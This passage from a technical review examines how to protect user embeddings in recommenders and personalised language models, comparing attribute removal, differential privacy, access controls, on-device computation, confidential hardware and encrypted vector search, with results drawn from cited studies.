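Removal also covers only the traits a company has chosen to target. Song and Shmatikov trained their gender classifier on photographs of people of a single race, and an attacker could still use it to tell four races apart about 61% of the time. The training data had no examples of different races for a removal method to learn from. To remove pregnancy from its vectors, a company first has to find out which of its customers are pregnant. Methods that edit a finished table of vectors also need to have a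 person's trait on record to determine which way to move that person's vector, so people who chose not to disclose a trait may get the least protection. A projection or a retrained encoder can be applied to everyone, including people whose trait is unknown.

Some traits are hard to separate from taste. In the film example, projection turns both Ben's (2, 0) and Chloe's (0, 2) into (1, 1). The system used to predict that Ben would give the horror film A a 4 and Chloe a 0, but now it predicts a 2 for both, because the direction that revealed age also separated horror fans from romance fans. Gender on MovieLens is easier to remove because it is only weakly connected to any one film. Religion in a grocery shop's data would be much harder, since hiding who buys halal meat would also stop the system from recommending it to them. Song and Shmatikov found a similar loss of accuracy when they tried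 to remove information about who wrote a tweet from a model that predicts the writer's age. The model's accuracy for age fell from 76.2% to 58.0%, while an attacker's accuracy at naming the writer fell only from 38.5% to 34.3%.

Removing a trait completely from a user's vector may not keep it from a language model. The model also reads the request, and some designs, such as that of Kavuru and colleagues, put a written history next to the soft tokens. If that history lists the purchases that revealed the trait, the model can infer it again. Cui and colleagues partly avoid this by projecting the internal vector after the model has read the prompt. Recommendations can also expose the trait. Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning*, point out that the recommendations people accept become part of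 their history and can reveal the trait later. They therefore give their built-in attacker the recommended items as well as the earlier ones. None of these studies tested whether the trait stays hidden once a language model combines the cleaned embedding with a request.

### When removal is worthwhile, and how to test it

Removal makes sense when a trait has little to do with the task and the likely attackers are not very determined. If a company doesn't want its film recommender to rely on gender, a loss of a few per cent in quality may be acceptable. Johansson also considers projection suitable for its original purpose of stopping a model trained on the data from using a trait. Removal can also make it harder for a marketing analyst to find the trait with a standard probe. But it is a poor safeguard for a published file of vectors, because anyone can keep attacking the file for years, using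 methods developed after its release.

The failures above suggest how a company should test removal before relying on it:

1. Divide the users into three groups. Use the first to fit the removal method, the second to train attackers, and the third to test them. Ganhör and colleagues tested on users the recommender had never seen, which also shows whether the protection works for new customers.
2. Freeze the encoder and train several new attackers from scratch, including a linear probe, a neural network, decision trees and a nearest-neighbour method. Add a de-censoring attack, and judge the protection by the attacker that does best.
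3. Treat an AUC well below 0.5 as a leak.
4. Vary the number of labels the attacker has. The attackers in the phone study knew the traits of 20% of users, while those in the main RAID tests knew 80%. Feng and colleagues found that 40% was already enough for effective attacks on unprotected vectors.
5. Test traits that were not on the list, and compare the recommendations with those of an unprotected system trained for the same length of time.
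6. If the vectors go into a language model, repeat the attacks on its activations and answers, using the prompts that customers would normally send.

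## What does differential privacy guarantee for a user embedding, and what does it cost?

Unlike attribute removal, differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn from an embedding, whatever methods or other data they use. It does this by adding random noise, but the amount needed to protect one person's embedding can obscure the information that made it useful.

### The definition

Suppose a phone computes its owner's embedding u and sends the company only a randomised version, M(u). The procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two possible embeddings u and u′ and any set S of outputs,

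Pr[M(u) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(u′) ∈ S] + δ

When δ is 0, the guarantee is called pure, and no output can be more than e^ε times as likely for one person as for another. A δ above 0 allows rare exceptions, so developers set it very low, often to one in a million or less.

This is local differential privacy, because the phone adds the noise before sending anything. In the central version, a trusted company collects the raw data and releases only a randomised result, such as an average or a trained model. The formula is the same, but u and u′ stand for two datasets that differ in one person's data.

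A pure local guarantee limits attribute inference. If half of all users have a trait, the odds that a given user has it are 1 to 1 before the attacker sees anything. Any output is at most e^ε times as likely for people with the trait as for people without it. The odds can therefore rise to at most e^ε to 1, and the attacker's guesses are right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time. The same reasoning applies to rarer traits, but with lower starting odds.

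| ε | Highest accuracy, trait shared by half of users | Highest probability for any one person, trait shared by 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 73% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 95% | 29% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98% |

These limits hold for every yes-or-no trait, however many labelled users the attacker has. The guarantee also limits re-identification, because by Carey and colleagues' formula the chance of picking out the right user among n is at most e^ε/n. A large ε means that the guarantee rules out very little, but it doesn't prove that a system leaks, because a real attacker may fall far short of the limit.

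Differential privacy limits only how much an attacker can learn from the randomised vector beyond what they already know. If a customer asks a chatbot which cheeses are safe in pregnancy, adding noise to her embedding does not hide the question.

### Why private training doesn't protect a new embedding

Much of the work on private embeddings concerns how to train the encoder. The usual method is DP-SGD. *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models* (Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the tables of vectors inside recommenders. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes how each one would change the model's weights (its gradient), and applies the average change. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C, which limits how much any one example can affect the update. It then adds random noise in proportion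 to C before updating the weights.

Training a model with differential privacy means that someone who sees the finished weights can't be confident that any particular example was in the training data. This addresses leaks like the one Xie and colleagues found in their email service, where a model had memorised a word from one user's replies. It does not protect the embedding that the encoder later computes from a person's history.

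Suppose a bank uses an encoder trained entirely on public data about people who aren't its customers. The encoder's weights reveal nothing about the customers, so the training is perfectly private for them, with ε = 0. But when the bank runs a customer's payments through the encoder, the resulting embedding is a detailed summary of those payments, and a probe can predict the customer's age from it.

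The guarantee doesn't extend to the embedding, which needs protection of its own. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that further computation on a private output can't weaken its guarantee, a property called post-processing, provided that the computation doesn't depend on the private data. An encoder reads the customer's history to produce the embedding, so it doesn't meet this condition.

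*Private Model Personalization Revisited* (Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily, 2025) studies a design in which many users jointly learn a shared matrix under differential privacy, and each user also has a short vector of their own. Differential privacy for the shared matrix would not protect a user's own vector if that vector left the user's device.

### Protecting an event or a person

Two systems with the same ε can offer very different protection, depending on whether ε covers one event or everything a person has done. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (Parsarad and Wagner, 2025) describes a rule for randomising a list of items. The rule keeps each listed item with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and adds each unlisted item with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, these probabilities are 73% and 27%.

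In their version of MovieLens, the average person's list contains 138 of the 3,258 films. A phone that applied the rule to the whole catalogue would send about 101 of those films and 839 others. This hides fairly well whether the person watched any particular film. But ε = 1 applies only to a single film. If two people's lists differ by 50 films, some outputs can be e⁵⁰ times as likely for one as for the other. Because men and women differ slightly over many films, the rule sets no useful limit on how well someone could guess a person's gender.

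The same problem arises in training. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, fine-tuned language models on Enron emails. The median sender had written 2 of the training records, but one had written 5,049. If each record is protected with ε = 1, adding these up gives ε = 10 for a person with ten records, which is no longer a meaningful limit. Tighter calculations exist for DP-SGD, but people with more records still get weaker protection.

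Chua and colleagues compared two ways to give everybody the same privacy guarantee. The first limits each person to a fixed number of records and adds enough noise to cover them all. The second samples people instead of records, averages each person's gradients, limits the size of that average, and adds noise. The second method usually worked slightly better, partly because it could use different records from the same person in different rounds.

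They also examined a newer method that is optimal in theory. It needs less noise when different people's gradients are nearly the same, but in these data the gradients were at least ten times too far apart for it to help. This is a discouraging sign for personalisation, which is useful because people differ.

### What private training costs

Chua and colleagues measured the perplexity of the email model, a GPT-2 with 125 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. It was 18.6 without noise, 28.3 at ε = 8 and 33.4 at ε = 1, with ε covering all of a sender's emails. On book summaries, where ε covered each book, perplexity rose much less, from 24.1 without noise to 27.3 at ε = 1.

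Ghazi and colleagues trained a model to predict clicks on adverts, using a dataset of more than four billion advert views. Its AUC was about 0.785 without privacy and between 0.731 and 0.736 with ε from 1 to 8. Privacy therefore reduced the model's advantage over guessing by nearly a fifth, and weakening the guarantee by raising ε from 1 to 8 recovered little of it. The guarantee covered a single advert view, so the protection for somebody who saw hundreds of adverts was much weaker.

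Private training can also be slow, because DP-SGD adds noise to every row of an embedding table, while an ordinary training step changes only the few rows that belong to the items in the batch. Ghazi and colleagues instead make a noisy count of how many examples use each row and update only the rows whose count is above a threshold. In a simulation with ten million rows, this made training about 177 times faster.

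Some users lose more recommendation quality than others, because patterns that few people share are hard to learn when training has to hide each contribution. Parsarad and Wagner tested four recommenders on film ratings and restaurant reviews. The best one lost less than 10% of its ranking quality at ε ≈ 1 with DP-SGD. Two others lost more, especially for people with unusual tastes, and the fourth got much worse for groups with little data.

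### Adding noise to the vector itself

The classical way to protect a finished vector is the Gaussian mechanism. It adds a separate random number to each coordinate, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

The sensitivity Δ is the largest possible distance between two people's vectors. If a company scales every embedding to length 1, two embeddings that point in opposite directions are 2 apart, so Δ = 2. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the square root is about 5.3, and σ is 2 × 5.3/0.5, or about 21.

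If an embedding of length 1 has 128 numbers, a typical one is only about 0.09 in size. The noise across all 128 has a length of about 21.2 × √128, or 240 times the length of the embedding, so the noisy version would give a recommender almost no information about the person.

An attacker would also learn almost nothing. Even one who knew that the original was one of two opposite vectors would pick the right one only about 52% of the time, well below the 62% limit for a pure guarantee with the same ε. The Gaussian mechanism needs this much noise mainly because δ is so small that even very unlucky draws must reveal little.

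### Ways to make the noise bearable

Shortening the vector leaves the noise in each coordinate unchanged, so the total length of the noise falls only with the square root of the number of coordinates. Cutting the vector from 128 numbers to 8 reduces that length from 240 to 60. Even a single number between −1 and 1 would get noise with a standard deviation of 21. A shorter vector also contains less detail about the person.

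Averaging over a group requires far less noise. If a trusted company averages the vectors of 10,000 people, changing one person's vector moves the average by at most 2/10,000. The added noise then has a length of about 0.024, which hardly affects the average. But the average describes the group rather than the individual, and placing a person in a group of horror fans reveals something about their taste.

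A phone could instead report one coarse category, such as a favourite genre, but this gives up nearly all the detail in the embedding. A standard method reports the true category with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1), where k is the number of categories, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With 12 categories, the report is correct 20% of the time at ε = 1 and 65% at ε = 3.

Another option is to weaken the guarantee for people who are very different from each other. *Multi-Selection for Recommendation Systems* (Sarmasarkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance-based version of the definition, in which the limit is e^(ε·|u − u′|) instead of e^ε. This makes similar people hard to tell apart, but may leave people with very different tastes easy to distinguish.

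Their test comes closest to adding noise to a real behavioural embedding. Each MovieLens user has a vector of 38 numbers, which give the shares of their liked films and of their disliked films in each of 19 genres. The phone adds noise to the vector and sends it to a server. The server returns a small model and several films that would suit people with similar vectors. The phone then uses the model and the true vector to choose one film, without revealing the choice to the server.

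At the highest noise level tested, the guarantee corresponds to ε = 1 for two people whose vectors differ by 0.2 in total. About three quarters of the groups of five similar users were at least this close together. But two people with no genres in common can differ by 4, which corresponds to ε = 20, so the server could probably still tell a devoted horror fan from a devoted romance fan.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues report that their system keeps about 97% of the best possible predicted rating, compared with about 91% for simpler methods that return one film. Most of this gain comes from letting the phone choose from several films. With five films and the highest noise level, the average loss was 0.167 points from a best rating of about 4.51. When the server ignored the vector and picked five films to suit users in general, the loss was 0.177. At that noise level, sending the vector improved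 the predicted rating by only about 0.01 points over sending nothing, which would have been perfectly private.

It may also be possible to prepare the language model for noisy inputs. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* (2026) describes a system that adds noise to a user's prompt before it reaches a hosted model, and uses a soft prompt to maintain answer quality. The system protects text prompts, so it's unclear how much this approach would help with behavioural vectors.

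### Larger values of epsilon

Many systems use a larger ε. For the vector of 128 numbers, ε = 8 reduces the noise from 240 times the vector's length to about 15 times. With that noise, an attacker choosing between two opposite vectors would be right about 78% of the time. The ε = 8 guarantee alone would permit almost perfect guessing, so the remaining protection comes from the particular noise the company used.

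*Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents an early example of this approach, a recommender called GERAI that is designed to use personal details such as gender and age without revealing them. GERAI randomises each user's details with ε = 20 and adds noise to the training objective with ε = 0.4. The ε of 0.4 covers one training example, which consists of a user, a film they rated and a film they did not. Somebody who rated 100 films contributes at least 100 examples, so simple addition gives a total ε of at least 40.

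In a test of GERAI on 943 MovieLens users, an attacker saw each person's past films and five recommendations. The attacker's F1 for gender fell from 0.851 against an unprotected version to 0.760 against GERAI. When the attacker used a decision tree, F1 fell less, from 0.635 to 0.619. The protection also reduced the recommender's hit rate for its top five films from 0.365 to 0.333. When ε for the personal details was lowered to 0.5, the recommender no longer captured people's preferences.

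The formal guarantee doesn't explain these measured attack scores. At ε = 20, the guarantee allows almost certain guesses, and the attacker also had the original film histories, which GERAI doesn't randomise.

### Hiding selected facts from a language model

Randomising only the facts a person wants to withhold loses less useful information than randomising everything. *Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the written profiles that assistants attach to a request. The user marks each fact as shared or withheld. The device copies the shared facts and replaces each withheld one with a random category from a public list, such as one of 12 occupation groups. Only this altered profile reaches the language model.

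The simpler of the two methods, DP-SLOT, chooses category y with probability proportional to exp(εᵢ · s/2), where s is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the category matches the true fact, and εᵢ is the total budget ε divided by the number of withheld facts. In one example with a budget of 64, the user withheld two facts, so each got 32. At that budget, a category that scores 0.1 below the best one is still about a fifth as likely to be chosen. DP-SLOT replaced the user's internships in cultural projects with "plant and machine operators".

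In the same example, the user had shared their occupation, cultural project manager, which largely revealed the withheld internships. The second method, DP-BLOCK, uses a small model to look for such connections and randomises the revealing fact too, so it released the occupation as "managers". This step is useful in practice, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover it, because that guarantee treats everything the user chose to share as public.

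Li and colleagues tested both methods on 500 requests with profiles, using invented sharing preferences. A second language model compared the resulting answers with answers based on the full profile. The table gives results for a budget of 64. The last column is the share of comparisons that the method's answer won minus the share that it lost.

| What the language model receives | Withheld facts revealed in the profile | Shared facts kept | Wins minus losses |
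|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 96% | 98% | 0 |
| DP-SLOT | 22% | 98% | −2 points |
| DP-BLOCK | 15% | 89% | −4 points |
| Withheld facts deleted, identifiers filtered | 7% | 74% | +3 points |
| No profile | 0% | 0% | +27 points |

DP-BLOCK never revealed more than 35% of the withheld facts at any of the privacy budgets tested, which ranged from 2 to 8,192. Methods that rewrite the whole profile could match this only by losing at least 82% of the shared facts. Most of these budgets are far too large for the formal limit to offer useful protection, so the measured disclosure is better evidence of privacy.

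The last row of the table casts doubt on the test of usefulness, because the judging model preferred answers written without any profile. These requests apparently needed little personalisation. The judging model also wasn't given the profile, so it couldn't reward an answer for suiting the person. The experiment shows that the methods keep shared facts in the profile, but it doesn't show that those facts improve the answers.

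Profile-DP also requires separate facts to mark, but a behavioural vector mixes them together. A company could convert the vector into a few named themes, like those of Kozaczuk and colleagues, and let the user withhold some of them. The original vector would then have to stay on the device.

### Why a vector refreshed every day spends the budget

Each new noisy copy of a person's vector reveals a little more. Under the basic composition rule, the privacy parameters add up, so a release with (ε₁, δ₁) followed by one with (ε₂, δ₂) gives (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂) in total. If the nightly file sent to the marketing firm uses ε = 0.5 per night, the total ε reaches 8 after 16 nights and 182.5 after a year.

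Adding up the nightly ε values overstates the privacy loss when the noise is Gaussian. An exact calculation gives an ε of about 10 for the year, with δ still at 10⁻⁶. The risk is still real, because an analyst can average the copies. If the true vector hardly changes, the average of 365 copies has about 19 times less noise than one copy. The attacker who was right 52% of the time after one night would be right about 82% of the time after a year.

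Reusing the same noisy copy causes no further privacy loss. If a language model receives only that copy, its answers are post-processing, so the original privacy limit holds however many questions someone asks. This guarantee fails if the prompt also contains the person's written history, as in the design of Kavuru and colleagues. Adding fresh noise to every answer would be much worse because, as Parsarad and Wagner point out, the privacy loss then grows with each query.

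The same distinction applies to Profile-DP. DP-SLOT can create one altered profile and use it for every request. DP-BLOCK may randomise different facts depending on the request, so its output is harder to reuse, and each new version adds to the total privacy loss.

A reused vector goes out of date. A company could refresh it monthly instead of daily, which cuts releases from 365 a year to 12, but recommendations would then lag behind changes in taste. It could also set a lifetime privacy budget for each person. Vu, Tran and Jiang (2019) do something similar for word embeddings in *dpUGC*, where each user has a budget and their data is dropped from training once it runs out. For a user embedding, this would mean no more updates. Waiting doesn't restore the budget, because anyone who kept the earlier copies can still combine them with a new one.

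## Who should have access to embeddings, and where should they be computed?

Suppose a payment company computes an embedding for a customer, Maria, every night. It stores the vector, sends a copy to a marketing firm, and turns another copy into soft tokens for a language model that runs on a cloud company's machines. Later, Maria asks the company to delete some of her payments. Access controls don't change the vector, as adding noise or removing attributes would, so recommendations lose no accuracy. But these restrictions protect only the copies the company still controls.

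### Storing the vector

An embedding should have the same permissions as the raw history behind it. An employee who may not read a customer's payments shouldn't be able to read a vector from which a simple probe can predict the customer's gender and age. In Cai and colleagues' study of AliPay, the attacker was an employee who had no access to personal data but inferred it from records of app use. Permissions therefore need to depend on what someone could infer from a table, even when it contains no names.

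*LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the security non-profit OWASP, gives similar advice. It recommends databases that check who is requesting a vector before returning it, and strict partitions between groups that share a database. Without partitions, one company's search could return another's embeddings. It also recommends recording every retrieval in a log that nobody can alter. Such a log can help detect an analyst who downloads a million rows for a job that needs fifty, though it can't stop her from copying them.

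OWASP recommends these measures for systems that search documents, but they also suit user embeddings. Its 2026 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications still includes vector and embedding weaknesses, in ninth place according to SC Media. OWASP's measures limit access to the vectors, but they have no effect on the cloud company's engineer, who receives the soft tokens legitimately, or on a stranger who sees only the model's answers.

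### Sharing it

The payment company may not need to send the marketing firm any vectors. It could select suitable customers for the firm and send back only the list. The list would reveal roughly one fact about each person, whereas a vector would let the firm test for any trait for which it can find labelled examples.

If the company does share vectors, it should use a different encoder for each purpose. Suppose it sends files from the same encoder to the marketing firm and to an insurer, with different random codes in place of names. Maria's vector is identical in both files, so anyone with both files can link her two rows. Separate encoders prevent this simple match, and the protection is stronger if each encoder also receives different data. If an encoder never receives pharmacy payments, its vectors can reveal Maria's health only through her other spending.

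This conflicts with the main commercial appeal of embeddings, that one vector can serve many tasks, as at Spotify. It also doesn't rule out matching. Someone who can identify enough customers in both files could train a network to translate between them, and vec2vec does this for text embeddings without any matched pairs.

A cheaper idea is to keep one encoder and apply a different secret rotation for each recipient. But a rotation leaves the distances between customers unchanged, so an attacker can match the rows by comparing distances. Known customers make it easier still. If the columns of X are the original vectors of 256 known people and the columns of Y are their rotated vectors, the secret rotation is

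R = YX⁻¹

provided that none of the known vectors is a weighted sum of the others. Applying the reverse rotation then recovers everybody's original vector.

Multiplying every vector by a secret number is even weaker, because an attacker can cancel the number by dividing each vector by its own length (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*). Unlike both methods, proper encryption makes the vectors look random and the distances between them meaningless to anyone without the key.

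### Using it in a language model

Once the vector reaches the language model, the company also has to control what the answers reveal. It can withhold the output probabilities from anyone who doesn't need them. This blocks attacks like the one that rebuilt people's film histories from a recommender's probabilities, but a stranger can still learn about the user from the answers themselves.

Limiting repeated requests makes those choices harder to interpret, because attacks like UMPeek depend on follow-up questions. But the limit would have to be very strict, since UMPeek had some success with only three requests per fact. It should also apply to the total number of questions about one owner, because a stranger can open several accounts.

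The most reliable output control is to switch off personalisation when the assistant deals with third parties. If neither the vector nor a written history enters the prompt, the answer depends only on the request and can't reveal anything from Maria's embedding. The assistant then can't choose a restaurant that suits her unless she shares a fact for that booking, such as being vegetarian. The filters tested against UMPeek were meant to avoid this inconvenience, but they either leaked a good deal or made the assistant less useful.

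The setting should depend on who will read the text rather than who asked for it. If Maria asks her assistant to draft an email to a colleague, the draft may be affected by memories that aren't mentioned in it. Fairoze et al. showed that such drafts can carry traces of these memories.

### Deleting it

Old embeddings are of little use for recommendations, but they help an attacker link records. Matching works best between data recorded close together in time, and if a service keeps a copy from every month, one of them will always be close in date to whatever the attacker has. Deleting embeddings after a short period limits this risk.

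Deleting payments from Maria's history doesn't change a vector that the company has already computed from them. The company has to recompute it, and it must delete the old one too, because the difference between the two can reveal what Maria wanted to hide. Suppose an encoder averages film vectors, and somebody watched A, B and D. Their vector is (5/3, 1). After they ask the company to forget D, the new vector is (2, 0.5). An analyst who kept the old one can calculate

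3 × (5/3, 1) − 2 × (2, 0.5) = (1, 2)

which is the vector of film D. Transformer embeddings don't subtract this neatly, but comparing the two versions could still narrow down what is missing. With an averaging encoder, the same calculation on two ordinary nightly files shows what a customer did that day.

A thorough deletion therefore also covers backups, stored soft tokens and the marketing firm's copies. If the company trained its encoder or soft-token network on Maria's history, the weights may also contain traces of it.

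### Keeping the vector on the phone

Maria's phone could compute the embedding from its own records and run a small language model that uses it, so the vector would never leave the phone. The company would have less to protect, and neither it nor its cloud provider would have vector access or internal access. Malware on the phone could still read the vector, and anyone who received the model's answers could still learn about her from them. This arrangement would protect her less for card payments, because the payment company already has the raw history.

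Phones can also train a shared encoder without uploading their histories. In this method, called federated training, each phone works out how the shared model should change and sends only the change. The server may still be able to work out the user's vector. In matrix factorisation, let p be the user's vector, q a film's vector, r the user's rating, and e = r − p·q the prediction error. To reduce e², the phone asks the server to change q by

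2ηe · p

where η sets the size of the step. This is a multiple of the user's own vector. Suppose film B is at (1, 1) partway through training. Ana's vector (2, 1) predicts a rating of 3, but she gave it 5, so her phone asks for a change in the direction of (2, 1). The server doesn't receive her rating, but it learns that her first number is twice her second.

A protocol called secure aggregation reduces this leak by showing the server only the sum of many phones' updates. That sum may still reveal traits of the group. Federated training also protects only the training stage, so if the phone later sends its owner's embedding to a language model in the cloud, the provider has the embedding.

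### A server that drafts and a device that corrects

Models small enough for a phone write worse answers than large ones. In a January 2026 paper, Salemi (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, describes P³, a system that combines a large model on a server with a small one on the user's device. The private profile stays on the device. To answer a question, the models take turns:

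1. The server's model drafts ten tokens. It has the question but no profile.
2. The device's model has the question and the relevant parts of the profile. For each drafted token, it divides the probability it gives that token by the probability it gives its own favourite.
3. If the result is at least 0.05, the device accepts the token. Otherwise it substitutes its favourite and discards the rest of the draft.
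4. The device returns the accepted text, with email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers from the profile blanked out, and the server continues from there.

Suppose the server's draft recommends steak. The device's model has the user's vegetarian diet in its context, so it gives "steak" a probability of 1% and "risotto" 40%. The ratio of the two is 0.025, so the device replaces "steak" with "risotto".

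Salemi tested P³ on 2,830 questions, using each person's past questions as their profile. A separate language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it covered the points that mattered to that person. The server models had 12 or 14 billion parameters, and the device models had 3 or 4 billion.

| What wrote the answer | Qwen 2.5 models | Gemma 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Device model with the profile | 0.395 | 0.535 |
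| Server model without the profile | 0.424 | 0.546 |
| P³ | 0.462 | 0.587 |
| Server model with the profile | 0.492 | 0.640 |

P³ scored 7% to 9% higher than the best private alternative and reached 92% to 94% of the score of a server that receives the whole profile. But the server already reached 85% to 86% of that score without the profile, so P³ achieved about half the improvement that sharing the profile would bring (56% with the Qwen models and 43% with the Gemma models).

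Salemi then measured how much the provider could learn from a question and its answer, using 200 examples for each of two attacks. In the linkability attack, a more capable language model had to pick the person's profile from five similar ones. In the attribute attack, the model had to pick the right value of a trait, such as religion or occupation, from five options.

| What the provider receives | Right profile | Right attribute |
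|---|---|---|
| Question, answered without personalisation | 22.5% | 55% |
| Question, answered by P³ | 24% | 58.5% |

P³ increased linkability by 1.5 percentage points and attribute inference by 3.5 points. When the provider received the full profile, it identified every attribute correctly. Most of the attribute leakage came from the question itself, and paraphrasing the questions beforehand made little difference.

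The added leakage is small, but the test can't measure it precisely. The differences are three and seven extra correct guesses out of 200, which could be chance, though the true values could also be several points higher. The attacker saw only the finished answer, while a real provider could log the drafts and see which words the device had changed. A change from "steak" to "risotto" is much stronger evidence about diet than a finished answer that mentions risotto. A provider could also collect such changes over many questions from the same person, but the test used one question at a time.

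P³ is also slow. An answer took 23.6 seconds on average, including 4.9 seconds for the device model. Both models ran on data-centre graphics processors, so a phone would take longer. Running the 14-billion-parameter model locally would require 32.4 gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a phone has. Existing commercial services don't let a user's device interrupt an answer and correct it partway through.

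These tests used text profiles. An on-device model could instead use a behavioural embedding, as a soft token that never leaves the phone, but nobody has tested whether the corrections would then reveal more or less about the user.

### Protected hardware in the cloud

If the company wants to run everything in the cloud, it can use a trusted execution environment, hardware that encrypts a program's memory with keys that the machine's operator doesn't have. Before sending any soft tokens, the company requests an attestation, a signed report of the software the machine has loaded. The hardware and attestation are meant to deny internal access to the provider's staff, including the engineer. They don't restrict what the answers reveal, and the company still has to check that the approved software doesn't record the soft tokens itself.

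Estimates of how much confidential computing slows a language model vary with the chip and software. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models at Anonym, a Mozilla company. The models produced 18% and 21% more tokens per second without confidential computing, and their first token took 22% and 28% longer to arrive with it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a slowdown below 10% on the same type of chip.

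Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a performance loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 chip when they configured it well, compared with 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they also explain the difference. Protection adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction sent to the graphics processor. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per token, this made the system 2.4 times slower. Bundling the instructions into one submission reduced the slowdown to 4%.

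*Confidential LLM Inference* and *EnclaveX* (2026) both report that protection adds the most relative overhead for short inputs and small batches, because the fixed overhead is spread over less computation. Replacing a long written history with one soft token might therefore increase the relative overhead, though the whole request would still take less computation.

Security is a bigger concern than speed. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a memory chip and the motherboard. The device costs under $1,000 to build, according to SecurityWeek. The attack extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, including the keys that sign attestations on fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). With a stolen key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected, which also defeats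 the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors among the affected platforms.

The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, but Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) argues that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves should withstand. This objection is strong for an embedding in the cloud, because the people the company wants to keep out may work where the machine is kept.

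A later attack on an older AMD processor needs no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret number from which the EPYC Milan processor derives its signing keys. The attacker must control the host machine and be able to change its firmware, which a cloud operator can normally do. They first ran their own code on the chip's security processor. They could not read the secret directly, but they could permanently switch its bits from 0 to 1. After setting each bit to 1, they restarted the machine and checked whether the derived key had changed, which happened only if the bit had been 0. Repeating this for all 256 bits gave them the secret, with which they could forge an attestation for any firmware version, including a fully updated one.

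Protected hardware still makes casual snooping by an engineer much harder. A company should choose current processors and ask its provider who can physically reach them. If the company fears an attack by the provider itself, it shouldn't rely on an attestation alone.

### Computing on encrypted vectors

Homomorphic encryption could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware, because it lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted result. Salemi says that running a whole language model this way is often more than 1,000 times slower, and no major provider offers it.

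Searching is simpler, because it mainly requires dot products. A recommender can use Maria's embedding as a query to find the nearest items, and a marketing system can search stored customer vectors for people who resemble recent buyers. *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on the same server, using embeddings of 8.8 million text passages. The speeds in the table are for searches that find 90% of the true nearest vectors, except for Tiptoe, which never reached that accuracy.

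| Method | What the server can still learn | Searches per second |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | The query and every stored vector | 48.7 |
| SAP (secret scaling plus noise) | Which vectors are close together | 53.4 |
| EMVP (encrypted vectors) | Which part of the database a search concerns | 12.0 |
| BNTM (encrypted, with checkable results) | Which part of the database a search concerns | 1.1 |
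| Tiptoe (also hides the part searched) | Nothing about the query's content or target | about 0.02 (estimated) |

EMVP's fourfold slowdown might be acceptable for many services. Tiptoe is much less practical, since it would need about 46 seconds per search and found at most 28% of the right results even in a smaller database. SAP appeared to add no slowdown when Kermarrec and colleagues tested it, but they set the noise to zero, and scaling without noise is insecure. Adding noise improves privacy but makes the results less accurate. The protection also weakens gradually, because a server that receives many similar queries can average the noise away.

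Even when vectors are encrypted, search results can leak information about them. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, an attack by a server that sees only the identifiers of the records each search returns. Similar records tend to appear in the same results, so the attacker scores each pair by dividing the number of searches that returned both records by the number that returned at least one. If two records appeared together in two of the three searches that returned either, their score is 2/3. The attacker then uses high-scoring pairs to group similar records, and a few known labels to identify what each group has in common.

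With labels for 1% of the records, SAGE correctly labelled 28% to 84% of records, depending on the dataset. In one set of news articles, it labelled 67% of articles correctly without any labels, using only an estimate of how common each topic was. The tests used text and images, but the same method might reveal traits of customers in an encrypted database if a marketing system searches it often and the customers' codes stay the same.

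Hiding which records a search reads would stop this attack but slow the search further. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving High-Dimensional Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) presents a way to do this when the database is public and the query is private. This would suit a film service, where the catalogue is public and only the user's embedding is secret. However, the search runs inside a trusted execution environment, so it is exposed to attacks on the hardware.

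Feng and colleagues protect stored documents without encryption by replacing their embeddings with decoys. For each private document, a language model generates questions that the document could answer. The system groups these questions by meaning and picks one at random from each of ten groups. It then stores the embeddings of these ten "shadow queries", in shuffled order, in place of the document's own embedding. A separate table links each shadow query to its document, so a real question still finds the document if it resembles one of the ten. The method does not protect the searcher's query.

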